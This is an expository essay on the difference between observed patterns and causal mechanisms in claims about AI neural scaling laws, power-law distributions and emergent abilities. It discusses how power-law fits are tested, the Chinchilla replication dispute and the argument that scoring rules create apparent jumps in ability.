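# Distinguishing pattern from mechanism in emergence and power-law claims about AI systems

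## What a pattern claim says and what a mechanism would add

A pattern is a regularity in what researchers measure about AI systems. A mechanism is the set of parts and interactions that produces the regularity, so changing them would change the behaviour predictably. Researchers have found many patterns in AI systems but relatively few mechanisms. People easily confuse the two, partly because a neat enough pattern looks like a law of nature, and most people assume that someone can explain why such laws hold.

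Most of these patterns concern neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Programmers start with random parameters and let an algorithm adjust them step by step to reduce the network's error. They do not write facts or grammar into a language model, as an introduction by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The adjustment process is called training, and the measure of error is called the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). If the network gave the correct token a probability of one in four, its loss on that token would be ln 4, or about 1.39. A probability of one would give a loss of zero. The average loss over real text never reaches zero because text is partly unpredictable, and the part that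 no amount of training can remove is called the irreducible loss.

Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. The random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different networks, so a gap between one small model and one large model may be partly due to chance.

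### Four kinds of regularity

The best-known regularity is the neural scaling law. When researchers train networks of one design at increasing scales, the loss falls along a smooth curve. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe that curve as a power law in computation, data and network size. Such a curve has the form y = a·x^(-b), so multiplying x by a constant always multiplies y by another constant. If the exponent b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would multiply the reducible part of the loss by about 0.89.

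A power-law distribution is something different, despite the similar name. If a million AI agents (programs that act on their own towards a goal) post messages on a website, the number of posts per agent could follow such a distribution, with most agents posting a little and a few posting an enormous amount. The probability density of a value x falls as x^(-α) above some minimum. If α = 2.5, then for any n above that minimum, about 32 times as many agents post at least n times as post at least 10n times.

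A scaling curve shows how one quantity changes with another across training runs whose scale somebody chose, while a power-law distribution shows how often each value of a single quantity occurs, without anyone choosing the values. People often confuse the two because both have an exponent and both can give a straight line on logarithmic axes. But a scaling law for loss does not imply that a few models have very large losses, and a lopsided distribution of posts does not indicate how posting would change if the agents ran on larger models.

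Sudden gains in ability are a third case. CSET gives the example of three-digit addition. Language models did this poorly until they reached a certain scale, when their performance jumped. In 2022, researchers mainly at Google called abilities "emergent" if larger models have them and smaller ones lack them.

Finally, some results resemble a phase transition in physics, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when it warms past a definite temperature. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the orbits of planets, and varied how many past positions the network could see. As they increased that number, the kind of quantity they could best read out of the network's internal activity changed, and they called this change a phase transition. Physicists use the term more strictly. Some transitions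 in physics have a critical point at which power laws appear, which is one reason people are so quick to talk of criticality when they see a power law in AI data.

### Three claims from one graph

Suppose a graph shows loss falling in a straight line on logarithmic axes. Someone might use it to claim that the data have this shape, that the shape will continue, or that a particular process produces it. These claims need different evidence, and the graph alone supports at most the first.

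To establish the shape, researchers need measurements over a wide range of scale, an estimate of how much results vary between seeds, and a comparison with other curves that might fit equally well. Many curves look straight over a short range, so a straight line there is weak evidence.

A claim that the shape will continue needs measurements outside the range of the fit, preferably with the prediction written down beforehand. Liu and colleagues' work shows why. They cut a coordinate into numbered bins and measured how well a network trained on sine waves had learned which bins lie next to each other. Their score was R², the share of the variation in true position that a straight-line readout from the network captures, with 1 as perfect. Across 64 to 1,024 bins and roughly 6,000 to 100,000 training tokens, the shortfall 1 − R² scaled as the amount of data to the power −1.15, and the fitted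 formula matched the measurements almost perfectly. But when they trained on far more data with 128 bins, well inside the fitted range of bin counts, the improvement largely stopped between one million and 100 million tokens. Extending the formula over that range gives a drop of about 200-fold in the shortfall.

A claim about process is even harder to support. Someone has to change part of the proposed process and find that the curve changes as predicted, and there has to be some reason to reject other processes that would give the same curve. This evidence is mostly missing for neural scaling laws. Simon and colleagues ask why the loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent, and answer, "We still do not know." They take the predictability of the loss as a strong sign that a simple explanation exists. That may well be right, but they also caution that most large-scale statistics of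 neural networks follow no simple law. The regularities that become famous are the neat ones, so their neatness is weaker evidence of a simple explanation than it first appears.

### Kepler's laws and Newton's explanation

Astronomy has a clear example of the difference. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the sun. The last rule is a power law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth is, and its period in years is 5.2 to the power 1.5, or a little under 12. The rule also holds for Uranus, which nobody in Kepler's lifetime knew was a planet.

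Kepler was right about the shape and its continuation, but he had no correct account of why planets move this way. Isaac Newton supplied one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton* entry, he worked out the mathematics of uniform circular motion while the plague kept him at home between 1665 and 1667, and noticed that it connects Kepler's rule to an inverse-square relation. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the planet's speed is 2πr/T, so its acceleration towards the sun is 4π²r/T². Substituting Kepler's rule, T² = k·r³, gives an acceleration of 4π²/(k·r²), so the pull falls with the square of the distance.

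Deriving Kepler's law from Newton's mechanism explains the constant k, which Kepler could only fit to the data. If gravity gives an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the sun's mass and G is a constant of nature, then k must equal 4π²/(GM). The mechanism also lets us work out that a planet at the same distance from a sun four times as heavy would complete its orbit in half the time. We could not learn this by fitting curves to our own planets.

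The mechanism also shows where the pattern breaks. Kepler's laws follow from Newtonian gravity only if the planets' masses are negligible beside the sun's, as The Astrophysics Spectator notes, and the ellipse law fails when other bodies pull on the planet. The same source makes a less familiar point: the equal-areas law would hold for any steady pull directed at the sun, however that pull varied with distance. Astronomers could have confirmed it to twenty decimal places without learning anything about the inverse square. Some patterns are compatible with so many mechanisms that confirming them hardly narrows the field. (Newton's theory has limits of its own, and physicists since Einstein have treated it as a close approximation that holds in limited circumstances.)

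In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated this episode with a neural network in the astronomer's role. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Its force predictions were inaccurate, and when the researchers searched for a formula to fit them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the slice of data they used.

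Liu and colleagues traced part of this failure to the way the earlier experiment had divided up the coordinates. After fixing that, they found that what the network learned depended on how many past positions it saw. A network that saw 100 encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network that saw only two encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The network with the longer window, which was closer to Kepler, made better long-range predictions, so someone judging by prediction error alone would have preferred the network that encoded the force less well. Vafa and colleagues point out, though, that being able to read a quantity out of a network does not establish that the network uses it.

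### Two accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science have tried to say what Newton had and Kepler lacked, and two of their accounts are useful here. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their examples come from biology. In one, a nerve cell releases molecules that drift across to the next cell and bind to its receptors, which changes that cell's voltage. A full description has no gaps between the stages. They call an account with gaps a mechanism sketch, as when the stages are A → B → C and nobody can name the activity behind one of the arrows.

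A proposed mechanism can be plausible and have no missing steps but still be wrong, so it is a hypothesis like any other. In the early 1950s the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins, which had no step for putting the amino acids in order. James Watson proposed that the amino acids dropped into shaped holes along a strand of RNA. His account gave each part a suitable role and agreed with the evidence of the time, but it was wrong. Biologists found that this RNA was nearly the same across species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly account for such different proteins.

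James Woodward's account of causal explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) starts from experiments rather than parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary in *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the account holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the reading isn't the cause. On this view, explaining something means providing a way to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

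Woodward adds that some causal relations hold under a wider range of interventions than others. The force in a spring is proportional to how far somebody stretches it, until they stretch it too far and it breaks. The law of gravity holds under a much wider range of changes. Both relations are causal, but we can answer more questions with the one that has the wider range.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Woodward defines causation in terms of intervention, which is itself a causal idea. The reviewer thinks this circularity is a problem if the theory is about what causal claims mean, but not if it is about how we test them. Testing is what matters when judging evidence about AI systems, so we can set the objection aside.

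The two accounts differ on what a drug trial explains. If patients chosen at random to receive a drug recover more often than the others, Woodward would say that we have found a cause and have a modest explanation. A mechanist would say that we still lack the drug's mechanism of action. Mechanists disagree with their critics, and among themselves, about how much detail a mechanism needs, and some critics hold that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Demanding full detail seems unreasonable for a large network, because nobody will ever follow every parameter. It is better to require that whatever a researcher leaves out makes no difference to the question. Coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few that still predict what the system does, is based on the same idea.

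### "The model improved because it was scaled up"

Writers on AI often say that loss falls as parameters, data and computation increase. For someone looking for a mechanism, this is an incomplete explanation, because nobody can yet say with confidence how those increases lower the loss.

The claim that scale lowers loss does better on Woodward's account, at least in some settings. When researchers train one design at many sizes and keep the rest of the recipe fixed, they are intervening on scale, and the loss changes in response. Neural networks suit this kind of work unusually well because, as Simon and colleagues stress, researchers can record every parameter and loss value during training. Within such a family of models, the causal claim is about as well supported as the result of a sound drug trial.

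But the sentence usually concerns two released products. Between releases, a developer may change the training data, the network's design and the training method along with the size, in which case comparing the two products doesn't isolate the effect of size. "Scaled up" also covers changes that can have quite different effects. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with binned coordinates, lengthening the list of numbers that represents each bin helped up to about eight numbers and hardly at all after that, while more data helped a good deal over the range they first tested. "Improved" might refer to the loss, which tends to fall smoothly, or to a score on some task, which may jump.

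Even if all of that is cleared up and the sentence is true, it leaves open why the loss falls as a power law rather than along some other declining curve, what sets the exponent, what would change it, and at what scale the relation fails, as the spring's does when it is overstretched. Newton could answer questions of this kind about Kepler's rule.

### Questions to put to a claim

Anyone who meets a claim of this sort can ask the following, roughly in this order:

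1. Do the data follow a power law, or would another curve or distribution fit them as well?
2. If an ability appears suddenly, does the jump survive a different way of scoring, and does it come back when researchers repeat the training with other seeds?
3. Which other processes would produce the same power law?
4. Where do the rival explanations predict different results, and has anybody measured there?
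5. What happened when researchers changed one factor and held the others fixed, and what did they find inside the network?
6. If the claim involves a phase transition or a critical point, what did the researchers vary, what marks the change of phase, and does the change become sharper in larger systems?
7. In a group of AI agents, does the regularity come from the agents' effects on one another, or would it appear without them?
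8. Does the change deserve the word "emergence", or would a plainer word do?
9. What evidence would settle the cases that remain open?

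## Testing whether the data follow a power law

Fitting a power law to any list of positive numbers gives an exponent, so an exponent alone is no evidence that the data follow a power law. Statisticians have a fairly standard way to test whether a distribution follows one. Scaling curves need a different method, because their losses are not a random sample from a population.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

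The logarithm of a power-law density is ln p(x) = −α ln x + constant, so the density plotted on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −α. Since Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century, people have estimated the exponent by plotting a histogram on these axes and fitting a line to it. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) explains what is wrong with this method and sets out a replacement that many researchers now use.

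"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" draws 100 numbers each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal (a distribution in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve). All three samples look roughly straight on logarithmic axes. The lognormal is the hardest to distinguish from a power law because its density on those axes is a parabola, and a short piece of a wide parabola looks like a line. The slope of the lognormal in this example steepens from about −1.6 at x = 15 to about −2.8 at x = 1,500, but a sample of 100 will usually contain no values as large as 1,500.

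Line-fitting can also get the exponent badly wrong when the data do follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values with a true exponent of 2.5. A line fitted to the histogram gave 1.39 with bins of equal width and 1.19 with bins that widened along the axis. The error bars on both were a few hundredths, so nothing in the output would have shown that the estimates were wrong. A high R² doesn't confirm a power law either, since a straight line can account for most of the variation in data that don't follow one.

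### The procedure for distributions

The replacement starts with maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. If the n values above some minimum x_min follow a power law exactly, their log-likelihood is n ln((α − 1)/x_min) − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min). Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min),

with a standard error of roughly (α − 1)/√n. On the 10,000 artificial values this gave 2.50.

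Suppose six AI agents post 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 80 times and we take x_min to be 10. The values of ln(x/x_min) add up to 4.46, so α = 1 + 6/4.46, or about 2.35, with a standard error of about 0.55. Six values are too few for a reliable estimate. The formula also assumes that x can take any value, but posts come in whole numbers. Clauset and colleagues recommend replacing x_min with x_min − ½ for whole numbers, which lowers the estimate to 2.26. The error is much larger when x_min is 1, where the uncorrected formula gave an exponent of 4.46 for whole-number data whose true exponent was 2.5.

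The analyst also has to choose x_min, since few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. If x_min is too low, the fit includes data that don't follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit discards good data. Clauset and colleagues try each candidate, fit the exponent to the data above it, and measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law. They choose the candidate with the smallest distance. In their simulations, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above the minimum.

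The best-fitting power law may still describe the data poorly. To check this, the test generates artificial datasets from the fitted law. If 5% of the real observations lie above x_min, each artificial observation has a 5% chance of being drawn from the fitted power law, and otherwise it is picked at random from the real observations below x_min. The test then fits a new power law to each artificial dataset and measures the distance between them. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that fit worse than the real one. A low value counts against the power law, and the test rejects it at 0.1 or below. About 2,500 artificial datasets are enough to get the p-value right to two decimal places.

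Small samples can pass the goodness-of-fit test even when they don't come from a power law. With 100 observations, samples from lognormal and exponential distributions typically passed. The last step is therefore to compare the power law with other distributions fitted to the same tail. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is positive if the data are more probable under the power law and negative if they are more probable under the alternative. A further test checks whether chance could account for the sign. The usual alternatives are the exponential, the lognormal, the stretched exponential, and a power law with a cut-off, which falls away exponentially at the largest values. The pure power law is a special case of the version with a cut-off, so the cut-off version can never fit worse. That comparison tests whether it fits better by more than chance would produce.

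Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 datasets that people had conjectured to follow power laws. The test firmly ruled out a power law for seven of them, including earthquake intensities, forest fires and links to websites. It did not reject a power law for the other 17, but they rated only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, as "good", meaning that the power law fitted well and no alternative was plausible.

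Two of the other cases show why both tests are necessary. The peak intensity of solar flares had the highest possible p-value, 1.00, yet a power law with a cut-off fitted significantly better. For the wealth of the richest Americans, the p-value was low enough to reject the power law, although none of the alternatives fitted better. The lognormal could be ruled out in only one dataset, and the researchers concluded that telling it from a power law is extremely difficult without an enormous sample. Comparison with the lognormal is therefore the most important one to make when testing a claim that AI agents' posts follow a power law.

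### The dispute over networks

The most public test of the method was in network science. A network consists of nodes and the links between them, and a node's degree is its number of links. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that the degrees in very different networks follow power laws, and that this happens because new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Researchers call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law.

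Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 networks from biology, technology, society and elsewhere. Many had features such as directed or weighted links, so they converted each network into one or more simple graphs and graded it by how many of those graphs passed. Only 4% of the networks met the strictest standard. In 29%, a power law was plausible for at least half of the graphs, and 49% showed no evidence of scale-free structure, even when the power law was only compared with alternative distributions. No social network reached either of the top two grades.

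"Scale-free networks are rare" reports that a lognormal fits as well as or better than a power law in 88% of networks. That figure includes the 40% in which the comparison was inconclusive. I would put more weight on the conclusive comparisons, in which the lognormal fit better in 48% of all networks and the power law in 12%.

Barabási replied to the preprint in *Love Is All You Need* (2018). He mainly objected that nobody should expect pure power laws in real networks, because nodes disappear, old nodes form links with each other, and some nodes are more attractive than others. Theory can predict how each of these changes the distribution. He compared rejecting the theory over such deviations to dropping a feather from a window and concluding that Newton was wrong about gravity, without accounting for air. He also objected that the grading can fail a network because of an irrelevant graph.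 For example, a citation network yields separate graphs for citations received and citations made, but only the citations received should follow a power law. In the preprint's own check on artificial networks, 62% of those grown by preferential attachment reached the lower grades and none reached the top one, while about half of the purely random networks also reached the lower grades.

The published paper partly answers the complaint about grading. When Broido and Clauset let a network qualify if any one of its graphs did, artificial directed networks grown by preferential attachment reached the top grade. So did 18% of the real networks, which is well above 4% but still a minority.

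The objection about pure power laws is harder to answer. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, define a power law more broadly, as x raised to a power times any function that varies slowly enough at large x, such as a logarithm. They used three estimators that converge on the right exponent for any distribution of this kind, and counted a network as a power law if all three put its exponent below 5, a limit they admit is arbitrary. In their own collection, 49% of the undirected networks qualified. But they also explain that no hypothesis test is possible under this definition, because at any sample size some distributions outside the class will look as if they belong to it, and vice versa. Finite data therefore can't really refute a claim that the tail would eventually become a power law.

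*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) uses a different test, borrowed from the physics of critical points. The test creates smaller versions of a network by picking nodes at random, then checks whether the degree distributions change with size as they should if limited size were the only cause of deviations from a power law. Many real networks passed the test.

Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes the dispute over scale-free networks to two ideas of what such a network is. One camp means a finite dataset, while the other means what the network would become if it kept growing forever. Holme adds that knowing whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters far more than knowing whether a power law fits it. I think this is right for many practical questions. If we want to know whether a few agents write most of the posts, a lognormal tail and a power-law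 tail can give much the same answer. The exact form matters when we want to use it as a clue to the mechanism.

### Where the standard test can mislead

The standard test assumes that the observations are independent, but in many systems they aren't. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) shows that correlated data can lead the test to reject a true power law and can make the error bar on the exponent too small. In simulations reported in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), the test rejected a true power law for correlated series of every length above 100. Agents that read and answer one another's posts are unlikely to produce independent data, so if the test rejects a power law for their data, the correlations could be the reason.

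Choosing x_min automatically can also bias the estimated exponent. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, proves for two standard network models that a version of the rule leaves a bias that shrinks no faster than the error bar as the network grows, so more data doesn't fix the problem. Wang also ran two versions of the fitting rule on 3,440 lists of degrees from the Broido and Clauset collection. For 10.6% of the lists, one version put the exponent above 3 and the other put it below. An exponent of 3 is the boundary between finite and infinite variance, and some well-known results about how epidemics spread depend on which side the exponent falls. For one co-authorship network, the estimated exponent was about 7 or about 4, depending on the range of thresholds searched.

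### Fitting a loss curve

Researchers fit a scaling curve by finding the one closest to the measured losses, usually with the form L(x) = E + A·x^(−b), where E is the irreducible loss. Because of E, the total loss is not a straight line on logarithmic axes even when the power law is exact, so a straight-line fit can be badly wrong.

Suppose the irreducible loss E is 1.7, the reducible loss at the smallest scale is 1.0 and the true exponent is 0.34. A hundredfold increase in scale multiplies the reducible loss by 100^(−0.34), or about 0.21, so the total loss falls from 2.70 to 1.91. A power law fitted to these two totals without E has an exponent of ln(2.70/1.91)/ln 100, or about 0.075, which is less than a quarter of the true value. It also predicts a loss of 1.35 after another hundredfold increase, well below the irreducible loss. The true loss would be 1.74.

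A measurement in between would reveal the error, because at ten times the smallest scale the true loss is 2.16, while the curve without E gives 2.27. The difference would be easier to miss with noisy runs or a narrower range. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two in practice.

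Including E makes the exponent harder to estimate, because both have to be fitted to the same data. In the example, the same two endpoints would give an exponent of 0.28 if we assumed an irreducible loss of 1.6, and 0.46 if we assumed 1.8. Researchers therefore need data from many scales, and they should report an interval on the exponent. They often estimate this interval with the bootstrap, which involves drawing a new set of runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refitting the curve. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the exponent varies.

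Researchers should also try other curves. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with exponential decay towards a floor. For loss as a function of dataset size, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller, both on text and on much simpler data such as random walks on graphs. This is good evidence against the exponential, but it doesn't rule out every other curve that flattens out.

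The hardest test is to fit a formula to smaller runs and predict larger ones left out of the fit. *Skaling* (2026) compares two formulas in this way. On a set of runs called Farseer, the formula from the Chinchilla work had an R² of 0.995, but its error on the most distant held-out runs was about three times its error within the fitted range. A second formula, with an R² of 0.998, roughly halved the error within the range. Its error on the distant runs was only slightly lower (2.32 against 2.46), so the difference in R² was a poor guide to the improvement there.

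### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the replication

The best-known dispute about a scaling law was over how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Training a language model takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with the same computation, a larger model must be trained on less data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best N grows as computation to the power 0.73. By that rule, with ten times the computation, the model should be about 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. They then used this result to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters,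 on about 20 tokens per parameter.

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. A small model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, lists of 512 numbers and eight layers has about 26 million embedding parameters and about 25 million others, so leaving out the embeddings halves its apparent size. In a model with lists of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, the embeddings are only about 3% of the total. Going from the small model to the large one multiplies the full count by about 130 and the count without embeddings by about 256. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes model size seem to grow faster with computation than it does, which raises the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy in two-layer transformers by changing whether they counted the embeddings.

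Hoffmann's team had blamed the gap on the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. The loss halfway through a long schedule is therefore higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for that length, which makes training on less data look worse than it is. Tomer Porian and colleagues tested this explanation in 2024 and found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential. They traced the gap to three other choices: how the teams counted the computation in the last layer, how long the learning rate took to rise at the start, and whether they tuned the training settings separately for each model size. These choices are unrelated to the shape of the curve, but they changed the exponent enough to reverse the advice.

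In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann's team estimated the best allocation in three ways: by training models of fixed size on varying amounts of data, by varying the size at fixed computation, and by fitting the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the runs. The third method gave a different answer from the other two. To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published figure by reading the position and colour of each dot.

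| Quantity | Original fit | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fit had two faults. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the team averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, which made the quantity to be minimised so small that the fitting program's stopping rule took effect before it reached the best values.

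The early stop also explains why some error bars were so narrow. Hoffmann's team gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. The program had also stopped almost where it started in the bootstrap, so every refit gave nearly the same answer.

The losses, recovered from the colours in a figure, are accurate only to about 0.01. But one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the early stopping, and the corrected fit agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio that the team had used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found its practical recommendation robust. The published formula, however, which theorists had been trying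 to explain, was wrong.

### How much the fit leaves open

A better curve-fitting program only partly solves the problem, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits*. They applied the standard procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest computation in the data, the estimates of how much computation it would take to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

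Some of this came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the best possible. But on artificial data, predictions from two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend giving the range of predictions from all the near-best fits. They also note that starting values and program settings vary considerably between papers, so two teams with the same data could publish quite different forecasts.

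Barkeshli and colleagues would drop the two-variable Chinchilla formula because it often fits significantly worse than other methods and has little theory behind it. They fit power laws in one variable at a time and use a small neural network to fill in the losses between measured points. This is more accurate, but it no longer provides a single formula whose terms people can interpret.

Passing all of these checks establishes a power law only over the measured range. Clauset and colleagues point out that two distributions can be indistinguishable within the data yet give enormously different frequencies for rare, very large events. Even when the form of a degree distribution is clear, Broido and Clauset consider it weak evidence about which mechanism produced it.

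## Checking whether a sudden gain in ability comes from the score or the training run

As researchers scale up a network, its loss can fall smoothly while its score on a task stays flat and then jumps. The jump may mean that larger networks can do something smaller ones can't. But a scoring rule can also make steady progress look like a jump, and luck in a single training run can produce one too.

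### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, mainly at Google, collected dozens of examples of such jumps. They called these abilities "emergent" and said nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Each point in their plots is one model, with training computation on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis. The scores stay near random guessing over a wide range of computation, then rise well above it.

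The best-known example is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported results for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in several sizes in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Current models add three-digit numbers without trouble, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret such jumps.

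A flat line on a plot of score against model size can mislead people. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the network's design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the suggested redesign.

Models can gain the same ability at different sizes. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggested that differences in data and design might explain this, and they did not claim that an ability requires a particular scale.

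### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden gains in ability come from the scoring. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of the right token, e^(−loss), then rises smoothly too. If a task gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting credit is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

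| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

Suppose an answer has ten parts, errors are independent, and the answer counts as correct only if every part is right. Raising the accuracy on each part from 0.50 to 0.70 removes two errors per answer on average but hardly changes the score, while going from 0.90 to 0.97 removes less than one error and about doubles the score. A short test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter, because a model with a true score of 0.001 has a 90% chance of getting none of 100 questions right and being plotted at exactly zero.

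The same arithmetic applies to GPT-3's sums. If we treat each answer as four independent digits, and take the accuracies as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, the accuracy per digit is about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. It rose by about 0.19 per doubling of size from 6 to 13 billion parameters and by about 0.11 per doubling after that, so progress per digit was slowing when the ability seemed to appear. This is a rough calculation, because a token can contain several digits and the errors within a sum aren't independent.

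Multiple-choice scoring can also hide gradual improvement. A model gets the mark only if it gives the right option more probability than any other, so raising that probability from 0.30 to 0.39 earns nothing if another option has 0.40. The score on a single question therefore jumps, but over thousands of questions the jumps should average out into a smooth curve unless many questions reach the threshold at about the same scale. This makes scoring a weaker explanation for sudden gains on multiple-choice tests than on long answers that must be entirely right.

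### What Schaeffer and colleagues tested

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the four sizes of GPT-3 then available on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased, but scoring the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct each answer showed gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which is what the paper's argument predicts.

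This is good evidence because only the scoring changed. But the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, and four data points can't show that progress was smooth across that gap.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks with 39 preferred scoring rules. In a hand-compiled list of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases used one of two harsh rules, multiple-choice grading or an exact match with the target text. That percentage would be weaker evidence that the scoring causes the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway. They partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps appeared under few of the other rules. The remaining cases used two other rules, so the figure doesn't mean that 8% of the jumps appeared under a gentler score.

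When the researchers replaced LaMDA's multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities a model gives to the options, the jumps disappeared. They could also create jumps by changing the score. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images improved steadily with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

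Some jumps would probably also appear by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and results from about ten model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some claimed emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but they don't conclude that emergent abilities are impossible.

### Jumps that survive a gentler score

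Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They found some support for it on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the right answer fell even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought it was incomplete, because many of their examples were classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit can't explain a jump.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted ability against loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them throughout training on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and maths problems, scores began to rise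 above chance only once the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues also tried continuous scores on the two sets of exam questions, one of which was MMLU. The probability the model assigned to the right option began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score improved before that point, but they argue this early improvement doesn't reflect any knowledge of the answers.

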